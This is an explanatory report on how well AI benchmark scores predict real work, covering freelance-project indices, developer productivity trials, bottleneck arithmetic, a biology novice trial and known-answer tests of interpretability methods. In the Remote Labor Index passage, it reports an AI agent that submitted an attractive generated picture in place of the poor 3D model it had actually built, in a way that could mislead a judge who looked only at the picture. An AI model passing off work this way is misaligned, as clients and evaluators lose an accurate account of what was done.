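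AI also seems to improve on many kinds of work at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue. They found little evidence that AI improves sharply on a few tasks while staying the same on the rest. So its performance on a sample of tasks is a better guide to its performance on others, at least for tasks like these, which a model can do entirely in text.

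### Why models can rank alike and still fail

A correlation between benchmarks describes differences between models, not how good any of them is. Here are invented scores for three models:

| | Test A | Test B | Paid work done acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 75% | 2% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 90% | 3% |

Every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, and one factor explains all of the variation. Test A scores predict which model does best at paid work, but even that model fails 97% of the time. Factor analysis can't reveal this because it starts by subtracting each test's average, which removes the information about how hard the test is. It also can't detect an ability that all the models lack, because they don't differ in it.

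Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, but shoe size doesn't help identify the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with only 96 configurations the drop could be due to chance. For a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month, a general index is likely to be less useful than the headline correlations suggest.

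The correlations also cover only existing benchmarks, which people mostly build for work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to grade. So here too, it is doubtful that the tested work is typical of the rest. Zhu's economic benchmarks don't remove this doubt, because the 11 benchmarks used to predict each one included the other three economic ones, and none of the 12 measures performance in an actual workplace.

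Even scores on ordinary tests don't always correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores for writing short programs and scores on a hard test of general knowledge. The study accepted comparisons with as few as five models, so the figure may be a fluke.

### Projects that people paid for

The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI can do paid work, using 240 projects from the freelance market in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the original professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects and earned over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare this work with what the professional delivered, and the score is the share of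 projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", which was accurate that autumn. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the scores Anthropic published on 9 November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

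Better models account for only part of the rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the later tests gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work until that agent approves it or the money runs out. Those conditions are fair for measuring what a model can do, but they differ from the ones at launch.

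The center, which created the index with the company Scale AI, also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to agree with people on older models, whose combined score was 3.3%. On two newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. This is a real case of the problem in the invented table. To judge a project properly, someone has to open the files in the right software and look around, which current agents do badly. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model but submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, that would have impressed a judge who looked only at the picture.

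The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they would not summarise these results well. Models can finish some programming that takes a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

Even a high score on the index would not show that AI can do a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want when the brief is unclear.

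To capture more of the messiness of ordinary work, Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI several parts of his job, and it failed at all of them. A larger test in October covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

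That doesn't mean 65% of the work was usable. An article with good charts and clear prose might earn two-thirds of the marks and still be unpublishable because its main figure is wrong. In November Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the best general scores on its Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither did these jobs to the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

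### Programmers with and without AI

Most people who use AI at work do part of the job themselves, so a model's benchmark score matters less than how much faster or better they work with it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

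The result surprised many people because the same models did well on programming benchmarks. But a benchmark problem comes with everything a solver needs, whereas these developers knew a great deal about their projects that the AI didn't. Programmers elsewhere seem to have gained even from simpler tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers. Those who had an assistant that suggests the next lines of code completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10 percentage points).

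METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers who had taken part before, and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers refused to join a trial that would have made them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

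Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, two of them take 1 hour and eight take 9.5 hours, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 76, a saving of 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in METR's data. AI saved about 6% of developers' time overall, but 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, though it can't show how much time AI would have saved on tasks that nobody submitted.

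### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose half of a job becomes instant and the other half takes as long as before. The job is then only twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Here are some values:

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
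|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Someone who measured a tenfold speed-up on one part and applied it to the whole job would be wrong by a large factor in every row but the last. The measurement would be correct, but they would have used the wrong rule to get from the part to the whole, just as it would be wrong to infer that an arch will stand because its stones are strong.

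*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for this effect in records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

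The gains shrank at each later stage. The project and release figures come from MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches:

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

In four app marketplaces, the team found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so at the start of a busy period, which would exaggerate the rise in commits. That wouldn't easily explain why releases rose so much less. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the work that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build and checking the code. A separate study of more than 700 software firms, described in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), also found more code without more finished software and identified human review as the bottleneck.

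Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs its inputs in fixed proportions. But the number of commits per release about doubled, whereas with exactly fixed proportions it would have stayed the same unless unfinished work was piling up. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means the proportions are fixed, like one driver per bus. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort, which is close to fixed proportions.

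To see what that implies, let A be AI effort and H human effort, each equal to 1 at the start and equally important. A standard formula for output with this elasticity is

Y = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort, output rises by only 26%. Giving AI and human effort equal importance is an arbitrary choice, and commits are a crude measure of AI effort, but the 24% gain is close to the 30% rise in releases.

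The same reasoning applies to AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the lab attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment. Writing code faster with an agent does not shorten an experiment that needs a cluster of chips for a week.

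The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's help is making up for research getting harder, or if that help became more useful during the autumn. The October account is better evidence for the period it covers, because it compares progress with a measured trend.

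### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model's user can also limit what the model achieves in practice. Biosecurity experts worry that language models might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, and the models' test results support that worry. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote a test of practical virology problems on which expert virologists averaged 22% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

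Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to see whether such knowledge helps a beginner. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Half could use the internet and the leading language models, including o3, and the other half only the internet. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted the results:

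| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast share completing the main tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The interval for the AI group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. People with language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so the models may have helped.

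The virology test measured how well a model answers questions, while the trial measured how well beginners did practical work. Experts write the test questions and include all the relevant details in technical language, so the model only has to answer. A beginner using a model has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

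### Gaps that closed quickly

Several low scores from the past two years were poor guides to later performance. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. On Epoch AI's tasks, models went from complete failure to two-thirds of the marks in eight months, though the later result came from a different set of tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

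Tests designed to stay hard haven't lasted either. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and leading models scored under 1%. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Scores here also depend on test conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle test, later gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard software.

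The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch index helps to explain why low scores are so misleading. Suppose a model's ability, measured against a test's difficulty, rises by the same amount every six months. With a step of 2 and a steepness of 1, the scores would be:

| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Progress is equally fast throughout, but someone who saw only the first score would think the model was nowhere near doing the work. Bottlenecks can produce a similar surprise. If AI makes 90% of a job instant, the job gets done ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast. The last few percentage points increase the speed far more than the first 50, which only double it.

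Careful field trials take a long time, which makes the problem worse. From October 2025 to November 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months. At that rate, a score published six months after it was measured is a quarter of the current top score. Hong and Kleinman's team published its results six months after its trial ended, and METR's first trial used models from early 2025. The doubling can't continue for long, since one more would bring the score to 83% and a second would take it past 100%.

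The gap between benchmark scores and real work can close with the next release if it exists because models make mistakes, but it may last much longer if it exists because a person has to check the code or learn to use a pipette. The study of software firms reported the human bottleneck as recently as October 2026, after agents had become far better at programming. The biology trial alone doesn't show how much of its result came from the models and how much from the beginners using them. Repeating it with current models and equally inexperienced people would help separate the two.

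## Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check their methods by applying them to a system that people already understand, such as a computer chip or a neural network that someone built to work in a particular way, and comparing the result with the truth. This is like testing a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight. They can't do this with a brain or a large language model, because nobody has the right answer.

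### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its roughly 3,500 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The resulting simulation runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow to play them, so the chip only started them up.

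Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds numbers and the registers that hold them. A successful analysis would have led towards that description.

The first experiment imitated studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

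| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

No transistor is specialised for a game, though the results could easily suggest that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose one of them carries the one when the chip adds, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs to carry before its first frame. Disabling that transistor would stop only Donkey Kong. The test would miss the countless other programs that need it, because three games are a poor sample of what the chip can do.

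The other analyses also produced results that look familiar from brain research:

| Analysis | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is one physical type, wired in different ways |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond to brightness | The examples with strong responses have no direct role in setting it |
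| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong | They work independently |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its memory signal | Correct, but this hardly explains how the chip processes information |

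Some findings were right. The fourth analysis, for example, also found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. But without the engineers' knowledge, nobody could have told the true links from the false one.

The wiring diagram was the most useful data. By combining it with the known response of a single transistor, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip perfectly. The composition rule therefore worked, and they could predict everything the chip would do, but the simulation alone didn't explain how the chip did it. The fly-brain models that correctly predict feeding could also fail to explain how the brain produces it.

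### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are noisier and far more varied than transistors, have many more inputs and work much more in parallel, and they warn against generalising from chips to brains. But they argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of component, no randomness and few modules, and researchers can manipulate every part of it. They therefore see little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails on the chip.

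That reply is good but not decisive, because a chip can also be harder for a particular method to analyze. A processor uses the same adder for every game, whereas a cell in the retina has a fairly fixed job and is only a few steps from the light. Comparing cells' activity with what the eye sees helped produce the successful model of the retina, but the same kind of comparison gave misleading results on the chip. The chip study should lower people's confidence in these methods much more where nobody knows what a region does than where its function is known.

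A second objection is that Jonas and Kording could have run better experiments. If they had made the chip repeat one addition, disabling transistors would have pointed to the adder. They accept this, and add that a researcher who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for one. But they point out that neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do only one thing, since even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. This defence doesn't apply to artificial networks, where researchers choose every input and can repeat it exactly.

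### Counting a chip's operations

Carlsmith used another chip to check the kind of counting behind his estimates for the brain. The V100, a graphics chip, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per tick:

2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors × 10<sup>9</sup> ticks per second = 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

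The chip's real capacity is about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The number of transistors and the clock speed are both right, but the estimate treats each transistor as doing a whole operation. In fact, many transistors have to work together on one multiplication, and others only store or move data.

Simulating a chip's parts can also take far more computation than doing the chip's work. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors and runs at about a million clock ticks per second. A transistor-level simulation of it, on a computer running at about a billion ticks per second, completed about 1,000 of the 6502's ticks per second. Each simulated tick therefore took about a million ticks of the newer computer.

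Many synapses may contribute to each useful operation, as many transistors do in a computer. If so, estimates that count spikes arriving at synapses are too high, possibly by a lot. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can vary in only about ten independent ways, which suggests that many of them represent the same things.

Dividing the brain's total by 200,000 would be the wrong way to correct for this, because it assumes that brains and graphics chips need about the same number of basic steps for each useful operation. The forum post *structural estimates of human computation* uses the V100's ratio as a conversion factor in this way. The ratio varies even among chips. The 6502 takes two to seven ticks per instruction, so the same counting method gives roughly 7,000 to 25,000 transistor operations per instruction, though its instructions are also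 simpler than a FLOP.

Carlsmith's synapse count is also less crude than the transistor count, because it counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If one in a hundred of the V100's transistors switched during a typical clock tick, counting only those would reduce the error from a factor of 200,000 to a factor of 2,000.

The count can also be too low. The V100's transistors form 80 large processing blocks. Someone who treated each block as a simple unit doing one operation per tick would get 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, about a thousand times too few. Treating a neuron as one simple unit would be the same mistake if its branches do separate computations. The chip check shows that choosing the wrong unit can cause an error larger than Carlsmith's whole range, which spans a factor of 10,000, but it doesn't supply a correction for brain estimates.

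### Networks built around a known circuit

Jonas and Kording had no score for how close each analysis came to the truth. Interpretability researchers can calculate such a score by building networks with a known circuit. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Because the program determines the weights, researchers know which components do what. But the networks look very different from trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and no two features share neurons.

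Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more natural networks to follow programs of this kind. They assigned a component of the network to each step of the program, then repeated this procedure:

1. Run the program and the network on one input.
2. Replace the result of one step in the program with its value for a different input, and do the same to the matching component in the network.
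3. If the two outputs differ, adjust the network's weights.
4. Replace the output of a component that has no assigned step. If the network's answer changes, adjust the weights again.

An earlier training method lacked the fourth step, so a network could pass the first three even though components outside the supposed circuit still affected its output. For example, if the program computes 3x + 2, one component could compute 3x + 2 while two others, outside the supposed circuit, add x and subtract it again.

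The collection has 86 small networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the circuit for choosing between Mary and John. In one comparison, the distribution of their weights was much closer than Tracr's to that of an ordinarily trained network (a divergence of 0.16 against 6.87, where 0 means identical).

Gupta and colleagues tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the true circuit above the others. ACDC, a slow method that removes connections one by one and checks the effect, did well. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from a quick method called edge attribution patching about 91% of the time. Against an improved version of the quick method, the figure is only 56%, which is too close to 50% to show that ACDC is better. ACDC also beat another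 of the five methods. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between those two.

A method can produce a good ranking without finding exactly the right circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten of these networks and had each return a circuit the same size as the true one. They then replaced the signals outside each circuit and measured how often it still gave the full network's answer. Three of the methods averaged about 94% or more on every network. The fourth, edge attribution patching, averaged 26% on one network and 59% on another.

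The improved version of that method averaged at least 99.7% on every network, and on nine of the ten its circuits did better than the true circuit. They can't all have been the true circuit, so a circuit that reproduces a network's answers isn't necessarily the network's mechanism. The true circuit can even fail such a test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values, accuracy on 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%.

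### From built networks to trained models

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst case because, they argue, a method that fails on these networks won't give faithful results on leading models. Jonas and Kording made much the same argument about the chip, and it has the same weakness here, since the built networks may be hard for reasons that don't apply to trained ones. Gupta's team noticed that the built networks had very small gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a signal changes. That may be why some of the gradient-based methods did badly.

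Success on the built networks is weak evidence too, because they lack some of what makes real models difficult. Each does a single task and has too few features for studying how features share neurons. Gupta and colleagues trained the 69 networks they added later in a way that discourages backup components, whereas the name circuit in GPT-2 has eight backup heads.

In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit. *MechRL* (2026) treats the components people identified in earlier work as "ground truth". It also usefully checks that removing the circuit ruins the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't reproduce it. But that earlier work may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues replaced components of GPT-2 one at a time and found that some outside the published name circuit mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer, which the original study hadn't analysed,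 changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

Geng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether results from built networks carry over. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one a standard faithfulness score preferred. The score compares the circuit's probabilities for each answer with the whole model's, after the researchers replace the signals outside the circuit. They then checked which circuit more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts. The score preferred the worse circuit this often:

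| Replacement for outside signals | Built networks | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average signals | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Error rates were 1.4 to 2.3 times as high in trained models as in built networks, so extrapolating from the built networks would have underestimated them. The order was the same in both columns, with the lowest error rate for signals from another prompt and the highest for zeros. Because the two sets differ in their tasks as well as their networks, we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap. With signals from another prompt, choosing the worse circuit in a trained model meant losing only one or two percentage points on average.

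The check on new prompts is also imperfect, because it too replaces the signals outside the circuit. On this check, one of the four published circuits for trained models, which completes Python documentation, gave the model's answer only 34% of the time. The ten known circuits gave it at least 97% of the time.

The replaced signals seem to cause many of the wrong choices. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the original signals around the circuits. The better circuit then got the better score in 96 of the cases. A circuit cut off from the rest of the model behaves differently, just as a neuron may fire at a different rate in a dish.

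Later benchmarks use trained models but have the same difficulty. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. It also found that features separated by the usual remedy for superposition were no better than plain neurons at locating the variables a model uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits. But the organisers scored circuits by their faithfulness, so a method may have won partly because it copes well with replaced signals.

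*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. If rewording the prompts changes the circuit, researchers don't yet have a reliable description of the part, and it is too early to extrapolate from it to a larger model.

### Predicting a second part first

A known-answer test checks a method, but it can't show whether one part of a particular brain or model is typical of the rest. Researchers can test that by holding out a second part. They predict it from the first, have someone measure it independently, and extrapolate to the whole only if the prediction was accurate enough.

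One test is to predict the number of neurons in the human cortex from the number in the cerebellum. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and makes up 10.3% of the brain's mass, while the cortex makes up 81.8%. Scaling by mass predicts 69 × 81.8 / 10.3, or about 548 billion neurons in the cortex. The real number is 16 billion, so the prediction is about 34 times the real number. A researcher who made this comparison would know, without counting neurons anywhere else, not to scale up to the whole brain by mass.

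The extrapolation would have passed easily if the second part had been another patch of cerebellum. Carlsmith warns that success stories in neuroscience may be a biased sample. Researchers should therefore choose the second part at random, or because it differs from the first, and decide in advance how large an error they will accept.

For the brain's computing power, the first part could be the retina, which Moravec estimated does a billion calculations a second. The second should be a circuit outside the eye with a known job, such as the brainstem cells that locate sounds. Carlsmith mentions a simpler case that could serve as a trial run, a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions and seems to add, multiply and take logarithms.

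Both parts have to meet the same standard, for example that the smallest program anyone can find predicts 80% of the explainable variance. Otherwise the comparison is meaningless. The seven-layer network that imitates one cortical neuron needs ten times Moravec's figure for the entire retina, because it has to meet a much stricter standard. The retina's figure would need measuring again by the shared standard, but suppose it stays at a billion and the second circuit compares with the retina like this:

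| Measure | Second circuit divided by retina | Predicted calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.01 | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Energy use | 0.05 | 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Synapses | 1 | 10<sup>9</sup> |

Suppose also that the researchers have agreed to accept an error of up to a factor of ten. If another team finds that the circuit needs 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> calculations a second, scaling by synapses passes the test and the other two measures fail. If it needs 10<sup>11</sup>, all three fail, and nobody should use them to scale the retina up to the brain. A single pass could be luck, so the researchers would want to repeat the test on several more circuits.

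When the claim is about a mechanism, the held-out part can be another model. Suppose researchers understand the copying circuit in a small model and want to claim that the same circuit does the copying in a very large one. They first choose a medium-sized model from a different family, which continues repeated random sequences correctly 90% of the time. Before examining its attention heads, they predict that disabling the heads that match their description of the circuit will reduce accuracy to below 30%, and that disabling the same number of random heads will leave it above 80%. They also predict that both results will hold whether they disable the heads by replacing their outputs with averages or with outputs from another prompt.

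A second team then runs the experiment. If accuracy stays at 70% without the matching heads, the model has another way to copy, and the claim about the large model loses its support. The claim also loses its support if removing random heads lowers accuracy as much as removing the matching ones. Passing the test would support only a claim about copying. Researchers who think the circuit also explains how the model learns from examples need a separate prediction, because induction heads mattered much less for tasks that require this in larger models than in the smallest one.

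Suppose a firm wants to know whether an agent can prepare its market reports. The agent correctly cleans 40 of 50 datasets. If this subtask is typical of the job, judges who haven't seen that result should accept about 40 of 50 summaries the agent writes from clean data. Chance alone could put the number between about 32 and 48. If they accept only 25, cleaning data isn't a typical subtask, and the firm shouldn't use the data-cleaning score to predict how well the agent does the others.

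If the agent does write about 40 good summaries, the firm can test the composition rule by having the agent clean 50 new sets of data and summarise its own results. Multiplying 80% by 80% predicts 32 successes, though chance could put the count anywhere from about 23 to 41. A count below that range would suggest that the agent does each step worse when it has to do both, like the models that measured blocks less carefully as part of a larger task. A count above it would suggest that the agent repairs its mistakes or that its errors in the two steps tend to fall in the same sets of data. Either way, the firm would need a different rule before predicting how often the agent will finish a whole report.
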